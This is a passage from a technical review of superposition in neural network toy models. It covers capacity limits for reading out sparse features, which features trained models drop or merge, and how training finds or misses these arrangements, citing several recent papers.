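A sharper estimate comes from Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*. Their main subject is computing logical functions of stored features, but detecting a single feature is the simplest case. With normally distributed random directions, the readouts of inactive features behave like independent normal noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/m). The largest of n − k such values is about √(2 log(n − k)) standard deviations above zero. Among the k active features, the lowest readout is about √(2 log k) standard deviations below 1. A single threshold can fit between them if

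m > k ( √(2 log k) + √(2 log(n − k)) )²

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this allows about 22 active features. The best threshold is then about 0.63, above the halfway point, because inactive features, which can cause false alarms, far outnumber active ones, which can be missed. With a halfway threshold, the limit is about 14. These are leading-order estimates for large layers, so they are only rough at this size.

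### Why the worst case is harder

If the readout must succeed on every input with at most k active features, the limits are much lower. For random directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantee success up to order √(m/log n). For equiangular tight frames with more than m + 1 features, they found the exact limit. It is half of

√( m(n − 1) / (n − m) )

where this number, the reciprocal of the Welch bound, is first rounded up and its half is then rounded down. For 50 features in 25 dimensions, the root is 7 and the limit is three, as in the earlier test. When n is much larger than m, the limit is about √m/2. One well-known frame has 276 directions in 23 dimensions, or twelve features per dimension, but here the root is 5, so the readout is reliable only when at most two features are active.

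The difference comes from how overlaps add up. Each is typically about 1/√m in size. When the k active features are chosen at random, their overlaps with an inactive feature have mixed signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √(k/m). This total can stay below a fixed threshold while k grows in proportion to m, apart from the logarithm. In the worst case, all the active features overlap positively with the same inactive one. The total is then at least about k/√m, so k can grow only like √m before the total passes the threshold.

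For 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, twelve randomly chosen active features produce interference of about 0.11 on a given inactive feature. The twelve that overlap most with that inactive feature produce about 1.3, more than the signal of an active feature. But there are about 2 × 10³⁹ ways to choose twelve features from 10,000, so a random input would almost never contain that set.

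No choice of bias or increasing activation function removes this difficulty. Garg and colleagues showed that their lower bound of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) still applies when the readout only has to separate active on/off features from inactive ones. An increasing function can't change the order of two readouts, so it can't separate inputs that the linear map puts in the wrong order. The equiangular result is consistent with this bound because n can't exceed m(m + 1)/2 in an equiangular frame.

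Ignoring constants, these widths are enough:

| Readout | Inputs | What it recovers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear map | Every input | Values, within a fixed error | k² log n |
| Fixed linear map, random directions | Typical inputs | Values, within a fixed error | k log n |
| Basis pursuit | Every input | Exact values | k log(n/k) |
| One threshold, random directions | Every input | Which on/off features are active | k² log n |
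| One threshold, equiangular directions | Every input | Which on/off features are active | k² |
| One threshold | Typical inputs | Which on/off features are active | k log n |

The rows for typical inputs seem more relevant to a network that only has to do well on average, but they assume that which features are active is unrelated to the features' directions. Real features occur in related groups, so an unlucky arrangement of directions could make a harmful combination common. Training can also adapt the directions to the combinations that occur, so correlations could help or hurt.

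### Why a fixed firing probability makes the number linear

An exponential number of features fits only if k stays roughly constant as n grows, so each feature must become rarer. If p is fixed instead, an average of np features are active, and adding features increases interference.

With a halfway threshold, the estimate above requires m to be about 8np log n. At p = 0.001, a layer of width 1,000 can hold about 13,200 on/off features. Doubling the width raises this to about 24,700, a little less than double. The logarithm appears because all n outputs have to be right at the same time.

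If only the average noise matters, even the logarithm disappears. The sum of squared overlaps behind the Welch bound also sets the minimum noise variance given earlier, and Cowsik and colleagues proved that this minimum holds for separate readout weights too:

τ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

This is an average over features, for values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and readouts that return each feature at full strength. If the noise may be at most some fixed τ, rearranging gives

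n ≤ m ( 1 + τ² / (p/3 − p²/4) )

When p is fixed, the expression in brackets is constant, so n can grow at most in proportion to m. The table shows the limit for a layer of width 1,000 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of a full-strength signal.

| p | Most features | Average number active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,320 | 132 |
| 0.01 | 4,020 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 31,000 | 31 |
| 0.0001 | 301,000 | 30 |

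A layer can hold about 3τ²m/p rare features. If the features are ten times rarer, the layer can hold about ten times as many, and the average number active at once stays near 30.

### The solution for large systems

Cowsik and colleagues used this noise limit to solve the toy model with equally important and equally rare features when n is large. Three numbers then determine the loss. These are the factor a that multiplies a feature's own value, the bias b, and the standard deviation τ of the noise relative to the signal. The expected loss per feature is

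(1 − p) E[ReLU(aν + b)²] + p E[(u − ReLU(a(u + ν) + b))²]

where ν is normal noise with standard deviation τ and u is the value of an active feature. The first part is the cost of false signals and the second is the error on active features. The network can choose a and b freely, but the width and firing probability limit how small τ can be.

Cowsik and colleagues built artificial weights that reach the smallest possible τ. They started with a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular. They kept m of its n rows and used the columns, rescaled to length 1, as feature directions. The table of overlaps looks like a Persian rug, which gave the paper its name. The trained models match the loss of these weights, so training in this setting reached about the best loss available to a solution that treats all features alike.

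The solution has two regimes. If m/n is much smaller than p, there are far more active features than dimensions, and the loss is close to p/3, about the same as storing nothing. If m/n is much larger than p, the loss is of order p²n/m, apart from a factor of at most log(1/p). Dividing by the variance of about p/3 gives a normalised error of order np/m, the average number of active features per dimension, up to the same logarithmic factor. To keep this error fixed at a given p, the number of dimensions must therefore grow in proportion to the number of features.

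This solution assumes that the network treats every feature the same way. A trained network can also drop some features to represent others better, which changes the behaviour at small widths.

### How features divide the dimensions

The dimensionalities Dᵢ, each feature's share of a dimension, add up to at most m. To test how close trained models come to this limit, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 equally important features, widths from 16 to 512, and firing probabilities from 1 down to 0.01. In nearly all of them, the sum was approximately m.

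They then proved what must follow if the total is exactly m. The key object is WWᵀ, an m × m table whose eigenvalues measure the total squared length of all feature directions along each main axis of the hidden space. A feature's share Dᵢ can't exceed its leverage ℓᵢ, and the leverages add up to m. If the shares also add up to m, every share must equal the corresponding leverage. This happens only when each feature direction lies entirely within a part of the space that has a single eigenvalue λ. Its share is then

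Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / λ

Features with different eigenvalues are at right angles, so they don't interfere. Those with the same eigenvalue form a tight frame, which covers its part of the space evenly.

For example, the triangle and opposite pair together store five features in three dimensions. The triangle's plane has eigenvalue 3/2 and the pair's line has eigenvalue 2, so each feature in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair gets 1/2. These shares add up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3 dimensions. This accounts for the fractions that Elhage and colleagues found, although a tight frame with more than one extra feature can have several different shapes.

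As Shi and colleagues note, in 2022 Scherlis and colleagues had already linked full use of capacity to tight frames in perpendicular blocks. The 2026 work adds the measurements and a way to identify the blocks from the eigenvalues, even if the features are in no particular order. The match was imperfect in the models with the rarest features, where the total fell slightly short of m and some features spread over several eigenvalues.

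A total near m is also less surprising in narrow layers than in wide ones. For random unit directions, the shares add up to about nm/(n + m). With 1,024 features, that is 98% of m at width 16 but only 67% at width 512, so a total near m is stronger evidence in wider models that training organises the directions.

The sum of the features' shares doesn't limit how many features a layer can hold. In the Hadamard construction, each of the n features gets a share of m/n, so the shares add up to m however large n is. Whether the features are readable still depends on how many are active at once.

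## Which features are left out when there is too little room?

When a layer is too narrow to represent every feature well, it can represent them all badly or leave some out. Trained toy models usually leave some out. Which ones they omit depends on how often each feature is active, how heavily its errors count in the loss, and which other features it occurs with.

### The cost of dropping a feature and the cost of keeping it

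Dropping a feature that is active with probability p adds an expected squared error of about p times the mean of its squared value when active, whatever the width of the layer.

Keeping a feature causes interference in its own readout and in those of other features. Both effects depend on the squared overlaps between feature directions, which average about 1/m when there are many more features than dimensions, where m is the number of dimensions. Keeping a feature therefore causes less interference as the layer widens, while the loss from dropping it stays the same.

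Guo and colleagues show that keeping only m features, at right angles, is never optimal when features are rare and independent, because storing at least one more feature opposite an existing one is always better. It is not yet settled how many more features are worth adding.

### Identical features split into two groups

Guo and colleagues studied this with 10,000 identical features. On average, 50 were active at once, with values spread evenly between 0 and 2. Every direction started with length 1 and a random orientation. They trained the models for 30,000 steps on fresh data, without weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights).

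At small widths, the directions split into the two groups mentioned earlier, one with lengths near 0 and one with lengths of order 1. The biases split in the same way. Since the features had identical statistics, only the random starting directions and the random training data can have determined which features were left out.

To count the represented features, the researchers used

r = (Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖⁴

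If some directions share one length and the rest are zero, r is exactly the number of non-zero directions. As the width grew, r rose smoothly until it reached n, when the two groups of lengths merged. The critical width m* is the smallest width at which the lengths form a single group. With an average of 50 active features, the models represented every feature at widths of about 350 and above.

Even below the critical width, r was always greater than m, so these models used superposition while leaving features out. The models represented the most features per dimension near the transition. Almost nothing changed when several settings were repeated with ten random seeds or when training ran for 50,000 steps.

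The loss fell slowly with width m below the transition and roughly as 1/m above it. This bend alone does not show that a model has dropped features, because the loss curve bends in a similar way for two versions that cannot drop some features and keep others. Guo and colleagues trained one version in which all directions had to have the same length, and another with fixed random directions in which only a shared length and a shared bias could change. The two groups of lengths are much better evidence that a model has dropped features.

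### Deriving the critical width

The transition follows from a fairly short calculation, which Guo and colleagues call the partial random projection approximation. It assumes that r features have the same bias and directions of the same length, while the other n − r have no direction.

Each dropped feature adds (4/3)p − p² to the loss. The 4/3 is the mean of the squared strength when values are spread evenly between 0 and 2. For rare features, the p² term is negligible.

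For the kept features, the calculation treats interference as normally distributed noise that is unrelated to the feature's own value. It also assumes that the directions cover the space evenly, which makes the average squared overlap as small as possible. An average of rp kept features are active, so when r is much larger than m, the variance of the noise is about

(4/3) rp/m

The next step is to choose the length and bias that minimise the error. If features are rare and the noise is small, the threshold calculation from earlier gives a cost for each kept feature of about

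(2/3) p² (r/m) log(1/p)

The average loss over all n features is then

L(r) ≈ (2/3) p² (r²/(nm)) log(1/p) + (1 − r/n)(4/3)p

The interference term grows with r² because each extra feature suffers interference and also adds to everyone else's. The saving from keeping features grows only in proportion to r. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number to keep:

r ≈ m / (p log(1/p))

This reaches n at the critical width

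m* ≈ np log(1/p) = k log(n/k)

where k now stands for the average number of active features, np. The width has the same form as the compressed-sensing bound for recovering sparse inputs, although here it marks the point at which representing everything minimises the loss.

With n = 10,000 and k = 50, the formula gives a critical width of about 265, somewhat below the 350 in the trained models. At width 200, it predicts that the network keeps about 7,550 features. Keeping all 10,000 would give an average loss of about 0.0044 per feature, compared with 0.0067 for dropping them all. Dropping only 2,450 lowers the average to about 0.0042, because the remaining features receive less noise. The critical width is twice the width at which keeping every feature gives the same loss as keeping none.

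The calculation also gives a different law for the loss on each side of the transition. Far below the critical width, most features are missing and the average loss is about (4/3)k/n. It grows in proportion to k and hardly depends on the width. Far above it, the loss is about

(2/3) (k²/(nm)) log(n/k)

so doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples the loss, and doubling the width halves it. At width 1,000, this leaves roughly 13% of each feature's variance unexplained. Measurements on trained models matched both laws well.

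The short formula for m* is less reliable about how the strengths of active features affect the transition. For other evenly spread values, with mean v̄ and variance σ², it becomes

m* ≈ 4σ²/(v̄² + σ²) · k log(n/k)

The formula predicts that more variable features need a wider layer. But in trained models with the mean held fixed, the critical width fell as the variance rose. Solving the approximation numerically, without the simplifications for very rare features, correctly predicts this fall. The formula is therefore a good guide to how the critical width grows with k, but not to the constant factor.

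The assumption of normal noise also makes the predicted loss slightly too high. Guo and colleagues measured the overlaps in their equal-length models and found that the average squared overlap had reached its minimum, so training could improve the noise only by changing its shape. Training produced noise with fewer large positive values, which are the ones that pass through the ReLU. The error in the predicted loss shrinks as m/n falls.

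### When some features are rarer than others

In real data, some features are active far more often than others. Guo and colleagues modelled this with a power law, in which the i-th most frequent feature is active with probability proportional to i^(−ε). With 10,000 features, an average of ten active per input, and ε = 0.2, the most frequent feature is active on about 0.5% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.08%.

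Below the critical width, more frequent features were more likely to be represented, and the rarest were the last to be represented. Dropping a rare feature adds little to the loss, but keeping it also seldom interferes with the others. Rare features are left out because of the noise on their own readouts, which is present even when they are inactive. By the earlier threshold calculation, the same amount of noise adds about 2.5 times as much loss at p = one in a million as at p = 0.01, relative to the loss from dropping the feature. Dropping a rarer feature therefore becomes the better option at a lower noise level.

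Making the feature frequencies more unequal, while keeping the average number of active features fixed, raised the critical width but lowered the loss. Leaving out the rarest features adds less to the loss when they are even rarer, so the network must be wider before it includes them all. The loss falls because the network can give more of its space to frequent features, whose errors occur more often.

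Among represented features, the more frequent ones had higher leverage, meaning a larger share of the layer's dimensions, and so received less noise. They could use a weaker threshold, set by a less negative bias. This left less shrinkage to undo, so their directions were shorter. Guo and colleagues derived all three trends by assuming small differences in frequency. Their formulas overestimate the effects, which is unsurprising because the most frequent feature is active five times as often as the average one.

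However, a long direction isn't a reliable sign of a rare feature. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found the opposite in a similar toy model, where frequent features tended to have lengths above 1 and rare ones below 1. This could be because their training included a term that pulled every length towards 1, or because many of their experiments used much more unequal frequencies.

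The same work shows that which features a model keeps depends on weight decay as well as the data. Liu and colleagues trained models with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, varying the strength of weight decay. With enough weight decay, the models kept about as many features as they had dimensions, generally the most frequent ones. The loss was then close to 4/3 times the summed firing probabilities of the dropped features. When training pulled the lengths of feature vectors towards 1, the models kept nearly every feature and reached a lower loss with the same number of dimensions. A feature may therefore be missing because of a penalty on weights rather than a lack of room.

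The division into represented and missing features also disappears when frequencies are too unequal. Guo and colleagues found a clear division up to about ε = 1, but at ε = 2 the lengths declined continuously from common features to rare ones. Word frequencies in natural language follow a power law with an exponent near 1, which is close to the limit.

### Removing one corner of a pentagon

In a small experiment, Elhage and colleagues tested what happens when one feature becomes too rare for a model to keep. They trained models to store five equally important features in two dimensions. When every feature was active with probability 0.05, the features' directions formed a regular pentagon.

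The researchers then changed the firing probability of one feature. The other four directions moved away from that feature's direction when it fired more often and towards it when it fired less often. Below some probability, the pentagon collapsed. The rare feature's direction dropped to zero, and the other four formed two opposite pairs.

We can estimate where this should happen if two features are almost never active together. A regular pentagon with the best bias has an expected error of about 0.016 whenever one feature is active. Two opposite pairs have no error unless the missing fifth feature is active, in which case the error averages 1/3. Let the fifth feature have probability q and the others p. The pentagon is better when

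0.016(4p + q) < q/3

which means that q must be above about p/5. A real pentagon can also stretch to favour the common features, so the collapse should come at a somewhat lower q.

Elhage and colleagues confirmed that the change is abrupt by tracking the loss of each arrangement and finding where the two losses cross. This is compatible with the smooth transition in large models, where each feature is still mostly either present or absent, but losing one of 10,000 features changes the represented fraction by only 0.0001.

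### How importance can offset rarity

If feature i is active with probability pᵢ and the loss weights its errors by Iᵢ, dropping the feature increases the loss by about Iᵢpᵢ times its mean squared value when active. Making a feature ten times rarer but ten times more important therefore leaves this increase unchanged. Doubling the feature's active values quadruples it.

An opposite pair shows how this affects the choice. For two independent features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, sharing a dimension costs (I₁ + I₂)p₁p₂/6. If feature 2 is rare, dropping it costs about I₂p₂/3. Its own firing probability p₂ appears in both expressions and cancels, so sharing is better when

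I₂ > I₁p₁/(2 − p₁)

If feature 1 has importance 1 and is active on a tenth of inputs, feature 2 needs an importance of only about 0.05 to be worth keeping, whether it is active on one input in a hundred or one in a million. By this calculation, rarity alone is no reason to drop a feature that could have a partner of its own. Rarity does matter when several features could fill the same place, because leaving out the one with the smallest product of importance, probability and mean squared strength then adds least to the network's loss.

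Importance also affects which features share a dimension. Elhage and colleagues compared the ways a network can represent three equally rare features in two dimensions, where two features had importance 1 and the third's importance varied. If the third feature is less important than the others, having it share a dimension with one of them gives a lower loss than having those two share. If it is more important, the loss is lowest when it has a dimension to itself and the other two share. If it is unimportant enough and the features are common enough, the network leaves it out.

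According to Scherlis and colleagues, when capacity is divided to minimize the loss, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less than that. This explains why features in their model with squares share dimensions only when they are rare. Each increase in a rare feature's capacity helps less than the last, so spreading capacity across features lowers the loss, whereas for common features each increase helps more than the last.

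Their formulas give the importance below which a model leaves out one feature when the others all have importance 1. For six features in three dimensions, with active values spread evenly around zero, this threshold is 0.18 at p = 0.1 and 0.018 at p = 0.01. So when all features become ten times rarer, the model can keep a feature about one tenth as important. These features have a variance of 1 however rare they are, so their importance already includes the effect of frequency on the error from dropping them.

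### Features that occur together

So far the features have been independent. If they aren't, the error from sharing a dimension depends on how often they are active together. Suppose two equally important features, A and B, must share one dimension. Each is active with probability p, and B is active on a fraction c of the inputs where A is active. If their active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the model has no biases, storing them in opposite directions gives an expected error of cp/3.

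The network can instead merge the features by giving them the same direction, as in McGrath's "confused" solution. This costs p(1/3 − c/4).

| Fraction of active inputs shared (c) | Error with opposite directions, divided by p | Error when merged, divided by p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.271 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.208 |
| 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

Dropping one feature adds 0.333p to the loss in every row. Two features that never occur together can share a dimension without adding to the loss, while two that always occur together are best represented as a single merged feature. Sharing and merging give the same loss at c = 4/7. For independent features, c equals p, which gives the threshold found earlier.

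Elhage and colleagues found perpendicular directions for correlated features only when there was enough room. With less room, the directions were close together, and with still less, the network merged the features. Merging features a and b keeps their main shared component, (a + b)/√2, and loses their difference, (a − b)/√2.

In one experiment, a network represented six features in two dimensions. The features came in three pairs, and the two features in a pair were always active together but with unrelated strengths. When the pairs were very rare, the six directions formed a hexagon, with paired features side by side. As the pairs became more common, the two directions in each pair moved together until they merged. Rarity thus helps keep even strongly correlated features distinct.

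Dependence between features can also change how many are active at once, without making any particular pair more likely than others to be active together. Guo and colleagues tested this by fixing the average number of active features at 20 and varying the spread around it. A larger spread raised the critical width, because interference is worst on inputs with many active features. The larger spread also raised the loss in models that represented every feature, but had little effect when most of the loss came from features the model left out.

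### What correlated words do to each other's readouts

Merging is an extreme case of a more useful effect that Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference. If two features often occur together and their directions overlap positively, each adds to the other's readout mostly when the other is present. In a linear model whose data vary along at most m directions, the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, exactly the amount missing from the feature's own signal.

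A ReLU model can use the same strategy when it has little room. Prieto and colleagues trained one on twelve artificial features that stood for months, with neighbouring months tending to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the model arranged the features in a circle in calendar order. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension.

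The models of Wikipedia text combined constructive interference with a threshold. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the output for "Christmas" was about 0.2 instead of the correct value of 1. Related words such as "December" raised it towards 1 when they appeared in the same passage, and context improved the output in 81% of passages containing "Christmas". When the related words appeared without "Christmas", a negative bias kept the output low.

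The word "Beatles" depended even more on its context. Its R² was near zero when it was tested alone but above 0.5 in real passages, and the same was true of the band members' surnames. It is debatable whether the layer represents such a word. Much of the layer's apparent accuracy comes from inferring the word from its neighbours, so the output is likely to be worst where "Beatles" appears in an unexpected context. Testing a feature alone can separate what a layer has stored about it from what the layer has inferred, which the usual normalised error can't do because it averages over natural inputs.

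A model with 200 dimensions could also reconstruct many rarer words only partially. Words about medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology still formed separate clusters, and even words with an R² below 0.3 clustered by meaning. The layer had kept what each word shared with related words but lost most of what distinguished it from them. Finding a meaningful direction in a layer is therefore not enough to show that the layer represents the feature itself.

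With 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to a cut-off of 0.5, and another 4,073 words needed a non-linear decoder. That seems to leave about 5,400 of the 10,000 words below the cut-off. As the width grew, the months moved to nearly perpendicular directions sooner than the Roman numerals, which are rarer in the text.

The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions than at 200, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Using interference constructively can work with shorter directions than filtering it out with a ReLU. In the linear case, the squared lengths add up to only m, whereas filtering needs a squared length of about 1 for every represented feature. Which strategy the network uses depends on its width, the correlations between features and the penalty on weights. Prieto and colleagues do not yet have a formula for the boundary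 between the two strategies.

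## Does training find these representations?

Training can find arrangements about as good as the best known. Cowsik and colleagues trained large models of identical features and reached the same loss as with their hand-built weights. But training can also stop at a worse arrangement, and it has the most trouble with rare features, which get little gradient, or none if a threshold sets their output to zero. The result also depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and the amount of data.

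### Why rare features are slow to learn

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, which is the rate at which the average loss changes with that weight. A feature contributes to the gradient only on inputs where it is active, so its contribution is proportional to the probability p that it is active.

For example, suppose that a feature in the tied toy model has a dimension to itself and no bias. If s is the squared length of its direction, its expected loss is (p/3)(1 − s)². With a learning rate of η, each step increases s by about

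(8/3) η p s(1 − s)

If η is 0.1 and s starts at 0.01, s takes about 1,700 steps to reach one half when p = 0.01, and about 170,000 steps when p = 0.0001. The gradient also arrives in bursts, because a batch of 1,000 inputs has less than a 10% chance of containing a feature with p = 0.0001.

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how networks learn 1,024 features whose frequencies follow a power law, where the i-th most frequent feature is active with probability proportional to i^(−a). In a linear network with one dimension per feature, training learned the most frequent features first. The number learned after t steps was proportional to t^(1/a), and the rest had barely changed. The loss falls very slowly because the rare features remain unlearned. At a = 1.1, ten times as much training reduces it by about 19%.

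When the same features had to share 128 to 512 dimensions, however, the loss fell roughly as 1/t in the middle of training, regardless of the feature frequencies, until it approached the limit set by the width. The losses of common and rare features fell together. In this model, the feature directions are random and fixed, and training adjusts a single matrix that all features pass through. An update driven by common features therefore also changes the readouts of rare ones.

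I would not conclude from this that superposition generally removes the disadvantage of rare features.

The usual toy model has to learn a separate direction for each feature, so learning the common features helps less with learning the rare ones. The comparison also uses raw losses, and a rare feature's raw loss is small even if the network ignores it. Chen, Chen and colleagues leave open why the loss falls as 1/t and whether learned directions would behave the same way.

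Some of the slowness comes from the training method, not the task. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) derives the same factor of p for an isolated feature in a sparse autoencoder and removes it by rescaling the gradient. On synthetic data with 16,384 features and the same number of latents, the full method recovered features better than ordinary gradient training, in fewer updates.

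### Silent units

A ReLU outputs zero for any negative input. If a unit's input is negative on every training example, small changes to its weights and bias don't affect its output. The unit therefore gets no gradient, and training for longer on the same examples doesn't help.

In the toy model, this is why training can't raise the negative bias of a dropped feature. The dropped feature's direction also doesn't have to be zero. In the pentagon that Chen, Lau and colleagues studied, five features sit at the corners and a sixth is dropped. If the sixth feature's bias is at least as negative as those of the corner features, about −0.28, its direction can be any vector shorter than about 0.24. The gradient neither lengthens this vector nor shrinks it to zero.

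A unit learns only from the inputs on which it fires. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) examines this in sparse autoencoders whose neurons have different target firing rates, set through their biases. The neurons most likely to learn a feature that occurs with frequency f are those with target rates between f and roughly √f. For a feature that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, that range is 0.01% to 1% of inputs. A neuron's threshold can therefore be either too high or too low for it to learn a rare feature.

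### Sudden jumps between arrangements

Elhage and colleagues tracked the dimensionality of each feature while training a model whose features all ended up in opposite pairs. The dimensionalities jumped between a few values, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did. The researchers suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps of this kind.

Chen, Lau and colleagues studied such jumps with six features in two dimensions and one feature active at a time. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped abruptly. The level stretches matched the losses of critical points, where the gradient is zero. The longest sequence they list has four stages:

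| Features stored | Outputs fixed at the feature's average | Silent outputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.062 |

The number of silent outputs in the table stays the same until the last step, when a silent output becomes active. We would expect a constant number if each newly stored feature comes from an output with a positive bias, which still gets a gradient. The other listed sequences follow this pattern at every step, and some end with only two or three features stored.

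None of these sequences reaches the hexagon, which stores all six features and has a loss of only 0.048. To see whether the hexagon was a reasonable solution for the amount of data, Chen, Lau and colleagues also sampled weights from a Bayesian posterior, which favours weights that explain the training examples well. The theory they used predicts which arrangement dominates by adding two terms:

(number of examples) × loss + λ × log(number of examples)

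The arrangement with the lowest total dominates. λ measures complexity and in these cases equals half the number of independent weight changes that raise the loss. It is 7 for the pentagon with a silent sixth output and 8.5 for the hexagon. As the dataset grows, the first term outweighs the second, so the hexagon should eventually dominate. The theory predicted this change at about 600 examples, and in the samples it happened between 600 and 700.

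The training runs used 1,000 examples, enough for the hexagon to dominate, but none moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. The researchers think this jump may be possible but very unlikely at any one step. These runs probably exaggerate the difficulty, because models with two hidden dimensions are unusually hard to train and the researchers started many runs near a square to make jumps easier to observe.

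### Different solutions with the same loss

A low training loss doesn't determine how a network divides features among its neurons. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) showed this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* with a network trained to decode features already in superposition. A fixed random matrix compresses 512 features into 64 input dimensions. The network passes these through a layer of up to 1,024 ReLU neurons with biases, then through a linear layer that outputs estimates of the original features. Each feature is active with probability 1/64, so an average of eight are active at once.

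To classify the neurons, they presented each feature alone and measured every neuron's response. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if its strongest response made up more than 99.9% of the total.

With 1,024 neurons, models trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but learned very different representations. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and the researchers could not work out how these models decoded their input. The mix of neurons changed little after the loss levelled off, so the researchers tentatively concluded that no path of equal loss connects the solutions.

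The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which guard against interference, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues used this difference to steer training. They started all the biases near −1, much larger in magnitude than the typical input of about 1/8, so no neuron fired and the gradient was zero. They then applied weight decay only to the biases, which moved them slowly towards zero without needing a gradient. Once some neurons began to fire, ordinary training could begin. They turned off the weight decay for the second half of training so that the final model minimised the original loss.

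These models were highly monosemantic at every learning rate and had about the same loss as before. Each still had 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of input dimensions. Together, these neurons acted as a nearly linear map that slightly raised each feature's output in proportion to its strength. Such a map can use at most 64 independent directions, which explains why there were about 64 of these neurons but not why there was one extra.

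#### Learning after the loss looks flat

Jermyn and colleagues also trained models on features with power-law frequencies, where the most common feature was nearly a thousand times as frequent as the rarest. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after the loss had stopped falling noticeably. They attribute this to the network still learning the rarest features. This is plausible because the rarest half of the features account for only about 7% of all activations under such a power law, so a network could learn or ignore many of them with little effect on the total loss.

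A flat loss curve therefore can't show whether a model will learn a missing feature later or would leave it out even at the loss minimum, as the narrow models of Guo and colleagues do. Tracking each feature's normalised error over a longer run would help distinguish the two cases.

The method for producing monosemantic neurons also worked less well when features were rarer. The biases had decayed further towards zero before the network learned much, and the final models were less monosemantic. Slowing the decay and training for longer partly fixed this.

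#### Two neurons for one feature

The features with two monosemantic neurons did not simply have a spare copy. One ReLU neuron can bend the output line only once. The network uses that bend to output zero for weak signals, which are probably interference, and must then fit all stronger signals with a single straight line. A second neuron adds another bend. A simplified version of the result is

output = 2 ReLU(x − 0.4) − ReLU(x − 0.8)

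where x is the apparent strength of the feature. Below 0.4 the output is zero. Between 0.4 and 0.8 it rises quickly, and above 0.8 it equals x. A second neuron can thus remove most of the shrinkage that a single threshold causes. The trained networks kept the output slightly below x even for strong signals, to allow for the small chance that the signal was false.

The bends were at about 0.4 and 0.8 when p was 1/64, and at about 0.3 and 0.6 when p was 1/256. The typical interference is about 0.2 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. So as features became rarer, the first bend rose from about twice the typical interference to about three times, in line with the earlier rule for thresholds.

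#### Does this carry over to real networks?

The most monosemantic models had twice as many neurons as features, and real layers may not have that many. With 256 to 512 neurons, starting from negative biases gave a slightly higher loss than starting from biases near zero. The data were also synthetic, with independent features and random input directions. When the task was changed so that the network had to output absolute values, the more monosemantic models had a lower loss, and negative starting biases alone did not reliably produce them. The experiment therefore shows that more and less monosemantic models can have the same loss, but not that they usually do.

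### Neurons that become polysemantic by chance

Features can share a neuron even when the layer has room for all of them. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) traced this to the random starting weights. They trained a tied model without biases on one feature at a time, using 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. They added an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute activations in the hidden layer.

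The penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, while the pull to represent a feature is stronger on weights that are already large. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink, until each feature is represented by a single neuron, usually the one it was most strongly connected to at the start of training.

Two features have the same strongest neuron at the start with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses its hold on the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and both features stay. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

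n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and still gives four in a layer of 4,096. The trained models followed the formula closely. Preventing such sharing by adding neurons would require on the order of n² neurons, where n is the number of features.

One reader of an earlier version, *Incidental polysemanticity*, objected that the result probably depends on features never being active together, and predicted that there would be much less sharing if they could be active together. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely occur together.

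A short calculation suggests that two features could keep sharing a neuron even if they sometimes occur together. Suppose one of their two directions tilts by a small angle φ towards an unused neuron. The L1 penalty rises in proportion to φ, but the error on inputs with both features falls only in proportion to φ². A small tilt therefore raises the total loss, so gradient descent can't separate the pair in small steps. We would need an experiment to find out how many pairs would form in the first place.

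### When the training data are limited

Most of these experiments generate fresh inputs throughout training. In a fixed training set, a rare feature may appear only once or not at all.

In Henighan and colleagues' data, a training set of 100 examples contains only about 950 of the 10,000 features, and fewer than 50 occur more than once. A feature that occurs in only one example can't be distinguished from the example as a whole, because it always appears with the same other features. Each example therefore behaves like a feature that is active once in 100 inputs and never together with another example. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of its authors described a single data point as the sparsest feature possible, which makes memorisation an ideal case for superposition.

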